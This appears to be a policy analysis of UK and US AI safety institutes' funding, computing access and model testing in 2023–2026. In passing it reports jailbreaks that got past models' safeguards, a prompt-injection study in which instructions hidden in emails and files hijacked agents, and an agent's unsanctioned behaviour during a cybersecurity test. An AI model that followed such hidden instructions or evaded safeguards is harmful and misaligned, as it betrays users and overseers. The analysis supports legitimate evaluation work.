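Tests of agents take more computing power. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by trying to break into a practice computer network. At each step the model normally has to process everything that has happened so far, so a task with twice as many steps can take four times as much computing power. Testers also repeat each task, because a model may fail once and succeed the next time. IFP adds that testers have to experiment with the tools and instructions they give a model to find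 out the most it can do.

For other work, an institute needs its own AI chips or rented ones. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a tester can run these open-weight models privately, which helps when the questions concern weapons. The chips must hold all the weights in memory. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol, has 1,362 units, each with four chips and about 864 gigabytes of memory. A model with 600 billion weights takes up 600 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it would fit on one unit. At two bytes per weight, it would need two units.

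Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) and research on a model's internal workings usually need the weights too. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mostly from the UK institute and the non-profit EleutherAI, went further and trained several small models from scratch. They wanted to know whether removing texts on dangerous biology from the training data would make a model safer to publish, so they then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, but they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

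The team needed about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,880 chip-hours, to filter the data once. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, training one model takes about 15,800 chip-hours and costs about $47,000.

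### What would one test campaign cost?

The following estimate is for agent tests through a company's API and assumes 200 tasks, each tried ten times in each of four setups, which makes 8,000 runs. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, half of them written by the model, so in a run of *n* steps the model reads 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. The assumed prices, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, are round numbers chosen for illustration. The last column assumes the company charges a tenth of the reading price for text the model has already processed.

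| Steps per run | Tokens read per run | Cost of campaign at full price | Cost with discount for repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 million | $56,000 | $12,000 |
| 100 | 5.1 million | $212,000 | $34,000 |
| 200 | 20.1 million | $824,000 | $108,000 |

At full price, a campaign with 100 steps per run would have cost about 0.25% of the UK institute's £66 million for 2025/26 and about 2% of the $10 million that the US institute could receive each year. The US institute could not have run many such campaigns, because by IFP's ratios a $10 million budget would include about $680,000 for computing. That would pay for three campaigns at full price or 20 with the discount.

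The estimate leaves out the servers for the practice networks and the staff who design the tasks and read the results. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year per technical employee, five people working for two months would cost about $290,000, more than the tokens in the 100-step campaign. A company that wants a government to test its model may also waive the charge for tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic have given free API credits to Geodesic Research, a small safety research group. The US institute's shortage of staff was therefore probably a greater obstacle to tests of this kind than the price of computing.

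### What did the UK institute use before Isambard-AI?

The Frontier AI Taskforce wanted its researchers to have the same resources as those at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. In its first progress report (2023), it said it was working with No10 Data Science, a data team in the prime minister's office, to get its researchers computing power for fine-tuning and for research on models' internal workings. It didn't name a machine or a supplier. The Taskforce most likely rented capacity from a commercial cloud company, since the new national machines did not yet exist, but the amount and cost are unknown.

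By its second report, the Taskforce had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol launch the Isambard-AI project, because large experiments on models' internal workings needed more computing power. Computer Weekly quotes the Taskforce's claim that these "great strides fundamentally change the kind of projects researchers can take on". The claim was premature, because the university was still buying the machine that September and October and began preparing the site only in December, according to a timeline in *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* (Williams and Alam, 2024).

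### Priority access to Isambard-AI

In November 2023, the UK government promised the Taskforce priority access to Isambard-AI and to Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge with more than 1,000 Intel chips. The two were to form the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's publicly funded AI supercomputers. DSIT repeated the promise in the new institute's founding paper but did not say how many chips or hours the institute would get. Priority access can mean anything from a reserved part of a machine to a better place in the queue.

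In April 2024, before Isambard-AI opened, Williams and Alam presented its security plans. They listed the institute among those sharing its capacity, along with the government's research allocation schemes, the university and a partner, NCC. Their slides do not include the size of any share.

The University of Bristol installed the first phase of the machine in March 2024. According to the university's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, early users began pilot work late that year. The full system launched in July 2025 and began taking users in August, 21 months after DSIT's promise to the institute. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and ranked 11th among the world's supercomputers in November 2025.

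O'Brien and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the institute used Isambard-AI. They ran their attempts to undo the models' safeguards on "the Isambard compute cluster". They don't specify which Isambard, but it was almost certainly Isambard-AI, because Bristol's Isambard 3 consists of general-purpose processors that are poorly suited to fine-tuning. Their paper came out in August 2025, so they must have used Isambard-AI before the full system opened to ordinary users.

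UK ministers strengthened the promise in the *UK Compute Roadmap*, published in July 2025. They guaranteed the institute a dedicated track on the AIRR, separate from the tracks for general users and for priority areas of science, and let it decide how to use its capacity. They again did not say how much capacity it would get. The institute evidently had some to spare by 2026, because Geodesic Research thanks it for access to Isambard-AI in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026).

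Even a small share of Isambard-AI would be valuable. A hypothetical 5% share all year round would give the institute about 272 chips and 2.4 million chip-hours. Renting that much at $3 an hour would cost about $7.2 million, or £5.6 million at $1.27 to the pound. That is more than 8% of the institute's £66 million budget, and the machine is funded separately. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes a route for small companies that allows up to 20,000 chip-hours, slightly more than O'Brien and colleagues would have needed to train one of their models.

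### What does the "£1.5 billion of compute" cover?

The AI Security Institute's website advertises priority access to "over £1.5 billion of compute" in the AIRR and the national exascale programme. That figure is roughly the price of whole national machines, which the institute shares with many other users. Other researchers use Isambard-AI, for example, to model proteins for heart disease, train language models in Welsh and spot cattle that may be ill. The website lists the £1.5 billion separately from the institute's £66 million budget, and adding the two would make the budget look more than 20 times as large as it was.

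The institute does not break the figure down, but it closely matches the £1.6 billion in the previous Conservative government's plans: £800 million promised for an exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh, £500 million more promised for the AIRR, and £300 million already committed to the AIRR. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the first two, as BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reports. It kept the £300 million, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. If the website's figure comes from those plans, more than four-fifths of it had no funding for the next ten months.

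DSIT said that the previous government had announced the £1.3 billion without putting it in the department's budget. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reported that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place". The Conservatives replied that officials had expected DSIT to underspend that year. Both claims could be true, because money left over in one year does not pay for a machine that takes several years to build and run. But the University of Edinburgh had relied on the promise and spent £31 million on a building for the machine.

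The government revived most of the plan in 2025. In January, responding to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, it accepted a target of expanding public AI computing at least 20-fold by 2030. In June it committed an extra £1 billion to this expansion and up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. Ministers planned to open the Edinburgh machine in 2027. A separate £750 million machine, announced in 2026 and described in the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, is due to join the AIRR in 2030.

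None of this reduced the computing power the institute could use between 2023 and 2025, and the delay mattered mostly for its later growth. The government kept the money for Isambard-AI, and the exascale machine would have served mainly the wider scientific community. Exascale normally means 10<sup>18</sup> precise calculations a second, the kind needed to simulate weather or molecules. AI calculations need less precision, so the same chips can do far more of them each second. Isambard-AI reaches 21 exaflops (21 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second) at the lower precision used for AI, but only about 0.2 at the traditional higher precision.

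### The US institute's options

The US institute had no machine comparable to Isambard-AI, and it is unclear what computers NIST could lend it. Congress had not funded the new AI testbeds that NIST wanted.

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE), whose laboratories ran four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in 2024, made the strongest offer. In its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which Locascio signed for NIST that August, DOE agreed to tell NIST which machines were suitable for AI tests, including classified cloud systems for staff with the right clearance. DOE also promised its "best effort within existing processes" to grant NIST's requests for computing time.

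Under that wording, NIST was in the same queue as others, and DOE reserved nothing for it. The memorandum was not legally binding and transferred no money, and each side paid its own costs. Either department could leave with 30 days' notice. DOE would lead the tests for nuclear and radiological dangers, while NIST would lead unclassified tests for other threats and negotiate with companies for access to their models for both departments. In the nuclear tests, at least, the government could use DOE's computers without the US institute running anything on them.

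No public record has turned up of the US institute testing a model on a DOE supercomputer. This is only weak evidence that it never did, because some of the joint work was classified and agencies have little reason to announce which computer they used. The UK institute's supercomputer use did appear in research papers, but the US institute had far fewer researchers to write them.

DOE and ten of its laboratories also joined the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the US institute chaired. Other members included the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health. NIST said each member would lend its expertise and technical infrastructure. The taskforce gave the institute more agencies to ask for computing power, but did not guarantee a fixed amount from any of them.

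NIST was also a partner in the National AI Research Resource pilot, according to insideHPC's *NSF to Launch Advanced Computing National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024). The pilot, the nearest American equivalent of the AIRR, pools computing power from agencies and companies for researchers. NIST's partnership doesn't show that its AI institute received any computing time, because a partner can contribute data or expertise without using the machines.

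AI companies were another possible source of computing power. The US institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, and the companies would supply the computing power for tests run through an API. It is unclear whether they charged for this or gave the institute credits for other work. Free access would have saved a small institute money, but it would not have let staff run open-weight models privately or train their own.

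The institute could also have bought computing with the $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund. The fund's description of the project lists tasks but not purchases, so it is unclear whether any of the money went on chips or cloud services. If NIST had spent $680,000 of it on computing, in line with IFP's ratios, it could have bought about 226,000 chip-hours at $3 an hour. All of Isambard-AI's chips together provide that many in less than two days.

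## What did these resources allow each institute to do?

The UK institute wrote many of its own tests, gave away the software it used to run them, and ran experiments with almost 77,000 people. The smaller US institute relied mostly on public tests, British software and experts from other agencies. The two published similar amounts when they tested the same two models in late 2024, although the UK institute had prepared more of its own material. When the institutes tested models before release, the AI companies decided how much time the testers had and how closely they could examine the models.

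### Tests, software and experiments in the UK

In April 2024 the UK institute tested five publicly available language models, and in May it published the main results on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to carry out tasks independently. The models answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. They solved hacking challenges written for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. Testers could get past the safeguards of all five models with basic techniques.

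This exercise needed little computing power, and it needed no special permission because the models were already on the market. It mainly required time from the experts who wrote the questions and judged the answers. The US institute was still appointing its leaders that month.

The UK institute also released Inspect, its testing software, for free. A tester can write a task once in Inspect and run it on models from different companies. The software sends the model its instructions, lets it use tools and records the score. In *Our First Year*, Oliver Ilott, the institute's director, and Leung reported in November 2024 that other governments and some leading AI companies were using Inspect, and announced dozens of ready-made tests for it. Both had reason to present the institute favourably, but the US institute did move its own tests to Inspect that autumn.

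Ilott and Leung wrote that building the institute's tests had taken "thousands of hours". Five thousand hours, for example, is about three years of full-time work for one person. That would occupy a tenth of a 30-person team for a year, or a quarter of a 12-person team.

The UK institute also provided the secretariat for the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey of the evidence by experts from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired it. The interim version came out in May 2024 and the full version in January 2025. The work required editors, coordinators and a host government that the other countries would accept, but almost no testers.

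The AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 depended on steady funding. It drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024 and tested roughly as many again in the following year. It found that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. An institute that tested only occasionally could have noticed this improvement but would have struggled to measure how fast it was happening.

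The report also found that safeguards were improving, but testers could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

The institute's research on persuasion needed money for participants as well as staff. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), published in *Science* by a team from the institute and several universities, reports three experiments. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The experiments involved 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The team also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

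Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Paid participants who have agreed to a conversation probably pay more attention than ordinary voters, so the effect in an election campaign could be smaller.

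If each participant took 15 minutes and earned £9 an hour, the payments would total about £173,000. That is 0.3% of the UK institute's £66 million for 2025/26, and about 2% of the $10 million limit on the US institute's yearly funding. The US institute could therefore have paid the participants, but it would have found it harder to spare the researchers to design the experiments, train the models and analyse nearly half a million claims.

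### Could the UK institute test models before release?

The British government negotiated access to unreleased models before the institute existed. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a meeting in May 2023 at which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let the Taskforce test their models. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", but they and the government had not yet agreed on what that meant in practice.

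The government first asked for the models' weights so it could study the models on its own secure computers. The companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and other governments might have demanded the same. British officials soon decided they could do the tests they wanted without the weights, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

They still worried that the companies could watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information, so they asked about harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to design advanced experiments with a harmless virus could do the same with a dangerous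 one.

By May 2024 it was unclear how well the companies were keeping their promise. In the same report that praised the institute's team, the House of Commons science committee was concerned that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* cites Politico's reporting that three of the four major developers had not provided the agreed access. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, blamed the voluntary arrangement for the lack of access.

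That month Hogarth replied, in effect, that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release, but he did not name it. TIME later reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release. Two of them said the institute had found no significant new risks. Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024, so it may be the model Hogarth meant. Testing a model from only one company out of four is also consistent with Politico's report, so the committee's concern was probably justified.

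Access improved soon afterwards. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's statement that the UK institute tested a near-final version of that model before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US institute. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude in October and OpenAI's o1 in December. By then, all three companies at Sunak's meeting had let the UK institute test at least one unreleased model. So within a year the committee's criticism no longer applied to those companies, although they still had no legal duty to keep giving access.

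### Guidance and agreements in the United States

The US institute began with guidance for developers. In July 2024 NIST published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which advised companies on how to anticipate, measure and reduce the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The draft met the 270-day deadline in President Biden's executive order. NIST published a second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the order.

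Guidance is a sensible first product for a small institute because a few specialists can write it without computing power, and outside organisations comment on it for free. The guidance was voluntary, so its effect depended on whether companies chose to follow it.

The institute's consortium began in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including companies, universities and non-profit organisations. They gave the institute far more expertise than it could have hired. But keeping 200 organisations involved takes time, and some of the members were companies whose models the institute would be testing.

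In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after their release. Until then, it had depended on others for information about unreleased models, such as the British results on Claude in June. Negotiating the agreements took staff time and lawyers but hardly any other resources. TIME suggested that the US institute might have a stronger position than the British one in the long run because the leading companies were American. In October, the Biden administration assigned the US institute to test new frontier models and work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

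The institute formed the TRAINS Taskforce in November. The taskforce probably helped most by lending it specialists in hacking, pathogens, chemical weapons and nuclear security, because the institute was too small to employ experts in all four fields.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The joint tests are the closest thing to a direct comparison between the two institutes. The institutes tested the same models at the same time, ran their tests separately and published the results together. They also advised each other on methods, so the comparison is not a strict experiment.

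Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) write that they tested it during a "limited period" before release, but don't give the number of days. They date the version they tested to 10 October. If Anthropic finished that version the same day, the institutes had at most 12 days to test it.

Staff first ran trial tests on a separate set of practice tasks and looked for faults that could lower the model's performance. They then adjusted the instructions and tools, ran the full tests and checked the results. In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, and software carried out its commands in an isolated environment.

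OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again had limited time for testing, and the early version they received often made mistakes when using tools or formatting its answers. Staff had to adapt their agents, run all the tests, fix more faults and then rerun every test. They published no tests of o1's safeguards, probably because their version lacked some of the safeguards planned for release.

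The table shows the main results, with the best score by any other model in the same test in brackets.

| Area | Institute | Material | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | US | 40 public challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cybersecurity, apprentice level | UK | Part of a set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Biology | US | 1,166 public questions | Below human experts in three of five categories | Below human experts in four of five categories |
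| Biology | UK | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Improving AI models | US | 9 public tasks | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | Adapted and public tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | Adapted and public tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Safeguards | Both | Public and private requests | Testers could usually get past them | No published tests |

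#### Cybersecurity

Claude solved one fewer challenge than the best other model in the American test and one more at apprentice level in the British test, and neither result shows which model was better at hacking. In the American test, Claude solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%) and the best other model solved 14 (35%). In the British test, Claude solved five of the 14 apprentice-level challenges (36%) and the best other model solved four (29%).

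The American test was cheap. The institute took its challenges from public competitions, corrected some errors and ran them with Inspect. It gave four models ten attempts at each of 40 challenges, or 1,600 runs of up to 100 steps. At the illustrative prices used earlier for 100-step runs, that would cost at most about $42,000, or $7,000 with a discount for repeated text. The fastest human team's time on each challenge also provided a free measure of difficulty. Neither Claude nor o1 solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes.

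The UK institute did more specialist work. Its staff and outside experts had written 32 private challenges, and reviewers rated the difficulty of each task by the skills it required. A specialist then helped Claude with a few tasks it had failed, to find out how much a human partner would have to add. In one of the hardest tasks, Claude found two of the three weaknesses in a system but could not complete the attack even with hints.

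Private tasks are valuable because a model may have seen the answers to public ones during training. Claude did slightly worse on the private tasks, which is consistent with it having seen some public answers, but the institute had too few tasks to be sure. The institute's extra work showed more clearly what Claude could do with help, but it did not make the scores much more precise.

o1 stood out more clearly in the American test. It solved every challenge that any other model had solved, and three more in cryptography. Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of its attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* adds that specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The US institute therefore had access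 to expertise that its own staff numbers do not reflect.

The joint report is inconsistent about o1's apprentice-level score in the British tests and doesn't explain why. It gives the score as 46% in one place, the same as the best other model's, and as 36% in the detailed results. NIST's summary also gives 36%, so that is probably the intended figure. But the report lists 13 apprentice-level tasks, and no whole number of successes out of 13 rounds to 36%. Five successes out of 14 tasks, the number in the Claude test, would. The institutes published the report 13 days after o1's release, and the error may reflect how little time they had to check it.

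#### Biology, software and safeguards

Only the US institute published its biology results. It used five sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills that already had scores from human experts. When Claude could use software for analysing DNA and proteins, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about genetic sequences. It was about as good as the experts at reading tables and clearly worse in the other three categories. The UK institute also tested both models in biology but withheld its findings, so the published reports understate how much work it did.

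Both institutes tested whether the models could write software and improve other AI models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the UK institute's tasks as "privately developed". This is misleading. The UK institute had more money than the US one, but it still saved time by adapting just over half of its tasks from METR and taking others from public collections.

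Small changes in how a test was run could affect scores as much as the choice of model. In October, Claude scored 57% on the US institute's nine tasks for improving AI models. The institute included the same version of Claude as a comparison in its o1 test, which used the same tasks but a different number of attempts and different limits on each attempt. The best comparison model scored 49% in that test, so Claude's score was at least eight points lower than in October.

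Both institutes found that in most cases they could get past Claude's safeguards and obtain answers the model should have refused, as researchers had done with other companies' models. The US institute used one public set of harmful requests. The UK institute made the finding more reliable by using several sets, including one it had written with advice from the Home Office, and by having staff check large samples of the automatic scores by hand.

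#### What did the difference in resources change?

The US institute published results in as many areas as the British one, although it had only about a dozen staff. It relied on other people's work and resources at almost every step, including public test questions, Inspect, borrowed experts and the companies' computers. It also tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B with the British and Singaporean institutes that autumn, while it was working on Claude and o1. NIST reports that the three institutes tried three public tests on Llama, mainly to learn how to work together. Their technical experts met every week in October and November.

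The US institute's smaller budget shows most clearly in a test it left out. It asked o1 each of 33 biology questions 20 times and took the most frequent answer, which raised o1's score to about the level of human experts. It did not do the same for the 600 questions on genetic sequences, citing "cost reasons". Twenty attempts at each would mean 12,000 answers per model. If an answer cost 50 cents, that would be $6,000 for o1, or $30,000 for all five models in the test.

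This is a small sum even for an institute with $10 million a year. It also suggests that the institute paid for at least some of its use of the models, or had a fixed allowance from the companies. The omission mattered because repetition had already changed the result on the smaller set. The published score for sequences may therefore understate how useful o1 was for that kind of work.

### Agent security and DeepSeek

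In January 2025 the US institute published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of attacks that hide instructions in the emails or files an AI agent reads. The institute tested an agent based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using its own improved version of a public set of tasks. New attacks that it developed with British testers raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. In another part of the study, repeating an attack 25 times instead of trying it once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

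The study suited a small institute because it needed only a few skilled people and a model that was already on sale. It also shows how a tester with little money for repeated attempts can underestimate a danger, because a real attacker can keep trying and each attempt costs very little.

The institute did not need any company's permission for its largest published evaluation of 2025, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), which NIST published that autumn, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one of the American models cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

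The differences in security were larger. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on the leading American models. When testers used a common technique to get past safeguards, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of clearly harmful requests, while the American models answered 8%. In a test of political content, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

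The institute had an interest in finding Chinese models worse, because it belonged to a department that promotes American industry and the administration had asked it to study those models. The 8% figure applies to one well-known technique, which American companies had probably prepared for. In 2024 both institutes had found ways past Claude's safeguards in most cases. The DeepSeek figures are therefore good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker than the American ones, but not that the American ones were strong.

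The evaluation still shows that the US institute could test seven models in one project less than a year after reporters predicted its collapse. The main costs were staff and computing. DeepSeek could not delay the evaluation or limit what the testers did.

### Which limits could more money have removed?

The institutes could not use their budgets to get more time with an unreleased model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long several outside testers had. Anthropic gave the UK institute Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before its launch. METR, another tester, did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, but it received a first version of OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before release and had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In these cases, testing time depended more on the company than on the tester's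 size or official status.

A larger staff can get more testing done in a short period. Ilott and Leung wrote that the UK institute could run several testing exercises at once, which would have been very hard for a dozen people. But testers often learn what a model can do by trying one approach, studying the failures and trying another, and extra staff can speed this up only so much. The UK institute had at least 30 technical researchers when it tested o1, but still wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities in the time available.

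The companies also decided how deep the access went. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* infers that the UK institute had only the shallowest kind in June 2024, because Anthropic had its own techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing but mentioned no special access in its account of the British test. The inference is uncertain because it rests on an omission. If it is correct, the institute may have recorded some refusals as a lack of ability. A richer institute could have put more effort into getting past the refusals, while Anthropic could have removed the problem by sharing a version of the model that did not refuse.

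Access to the weights of frontier models would have required money as well as the companies' consent. TIME reported in January 2025 that the UK institute lacked the infrastructure, expertise and access to study these weights for dangers. Getting them that year would therefore have been of limited use. Irving said that the institute would ask again, "more intensely", if it later needed them. Its researchers gained some of this expertise in 2025 by working on small models. As they did, the companies' refusal to share the weights became a more important obstacle.

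More money would have helped with private test tasks, repeated attempts and experiments with people. In both joint tests, the institutes spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, and they warned that the results might therefore understate what the models could do. A criminal or a foreign government could spend far more on a valuable target. Both institutes also wanted studies of how much AI helped people with practical biology or hacking, which test scores alone cannot show.

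The voluntary system also affected what the testers could do with their findings. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid without legal powers. In 2024 the Labour government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. It had also promised binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, but no such rules had reached Parliament by January 2025.

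The institute often kept its results secret to protect security and intellectual property, and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them. It is therefore hard to judge how much its tests improved safety. When the government published the Trends Report, it wrote that the institute was working with companies to strengthen safeguards, and safeguards did improve over those two years. But the companies had their own reasons to improve them, including their customers and their reputations.

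More capable models placed new demands on the AI Security Institute's resources. By October 2026 the institute had reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during a routine cybersecurity test and had begun to make its testing environment more secure. It had also released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, to save computing power for tests whose results were still uncertain.

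## How large was the gap, and what would have been enough?

In 2025/26 the UK institute had about six times as much money as the US institute if a yearly share of the US institute's advance from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) is counted, and about nine times as much if it isn't. The better-known ratio of more than twelve to one compares a £100 million fund for several years and purposes with a $10 million limit for a single year. Whether the US institute had enough depends on which tasks it was meant to do. In the most detailed published costing, IFP estimates that a basic programme of tests and standards would cost $26 million a year, and that everything the Trump administration has assigned to the institute would cost $84 million.

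### From twelve to one to six to one

*Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal* (Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues, 2024) converted the UK's £100 million into $126 million and described it as more than ten times the US institute's allocation. These figures imply a ratio of 12.6. The paper argued that the United States needed far more money to hire AI researchers and build tests. That may well have been right, but the ratio does not show the yearly gap.

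Yearly sums can be compared for 2025/26, when DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted pounds at about $1.34 in October 2026, which makes that $88.4 million. At the older rate it would be $83.2 million, so the choice of rate changes the ratios by only about 6%. The two countries' financial years start six months apart, but this doesn't affect the comparison because the US limit was $10 million in both fiscal 2025 and 2026.

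Dividing $88.4 million by $10 million gives 8.8. IFP spreads the $10 million TMF advance over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which raises the US total to $15 million a year and lowers the ratio to 5.9. But NIST probably has to repay at least half of the advance. If it repays half, the net gain is $2.5 million a year and the ratio is 7.1.

| UK money | US money | Ratio | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100m start-up fund ($126m) | $10m limit for one year | 12.6 | Compares several years and purposes with one year |
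| £66m for 2025/26 ($88.4m) | $10m limit | 8.8 | Omits the TMF advance |
| £66m for 2025/26 ($88.4m) | $15m, including a share of the advance | 5.9 | Treats a partly repayable advance as income |
| £66m for 2025/26 ($88.4m) | $55m for NIST's AI work | 1.6 | Adds wider AI research on the US side only |

Published ratios of UK to US funding differ mainly because sources use different US totals. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the UK institute had almost six times the funding of its US counterpart, using a US total of $15 million. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) used $10 million and described it as about one-eighth of the British budget. That ratio matches the £60 million ($80.4 million) planned for the UK institute in 2026/27.

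The last row of the table uses the $55 million minimum that Congress set for NIST's AI research and measurement science in fiscal 2026. The wording that Federal Budget IQ quotes does not make clear whether this includes the institute's $10 million. If it doesn't, the US total is $65 million and the ratio falls to 1.4. This comparison, in which the two countries look almost equal, favours the United States because NIST's AI money covers standards and research that have little to do with testing frontier models, and Britain pays for similar work outside its institute. DSIT lists £130 million for the National Measurement System, Britain's network of measurement laboratories, as a separate item in the same table as the institute's £66 million. A fair comparison would add the AI part of that sum, and of Britain's research grants, to the British side.

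The gap probably began to widen again in late 2026. If the government spreads the additional £120 million from the October Budget over three years, the UK institute will have £100 million a year, or $134 million. By IFP's reckoning, the US institute's TMF money was for fiscal 2025 and 2026, which leaves only the $10 million. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports, citing the Congressional Research Service, that Congress had passed no regular appropriation by 1 October and that a stopgap law runs to 11 December. The article is about military construction, but if the law treats NIST in the same way, the US limit will still be $10 million. The ratio would then be 13.4, so the old headline figure, which was misleading in 2023, could be about right for 2027.

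IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its total budget to its institute as Britain does. This looks too high. It is 9.6 times Britain's $88.4 million, but US federal spending of roughly $7 trillion is only about four times British public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion, which would make the equivalent around $350 million. IFP may have left out the parts of British spending that departments do not control, such as pensions and debt interest.

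### Grants, overheads and other agencies

The UK institute's grants to outside researchers cost it at most about £9.5 million a year if it pays them over three years. Subtracting them leaves £56.5 million ($75.7 million), about five times the US institute's $15 million. The US institute may also have spent some of its money on outside contracts, which this comparison doesn't subtract, so the gap may be slightly larger.

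Overheads are harder to correct for. IFP calculated from NIST's 2025 budget submission that the laboratories' internal costs are 1.78 times their salaries, so for every $100 of salary, NIST spends another $78 on things like benefits, equipment and buildings. It is unclear whether the institute's full share of these costs came out of the $10 million or whether NIST paid for it from other budgets, in which case the $10 million bought more than it seems to. The same uncertainty affects the UK institute, because DSIT may have paid for its offices, lawyers and recruiters separately. Correcting for overheads could therefore move the ratio in either direction.

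Counting work by other agencies could change the comparison much more. Kraprayoon and colleagues note that the fiscal 2025 request included $455 million for the Department of Energy's work on AI, cybersecurity and the resilience of the energy sector. Some of this was for tools to test whether AI could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats, which is close to the institute's work. The rest was for computing, building new models and training researchers. If 5% of the request had gone to such tests, the American total would have risen from $15 million to about $38 million, and the British lead would have shrunk to 2.3 to one. The 5% is illustrative, and the $455 million was only a request.

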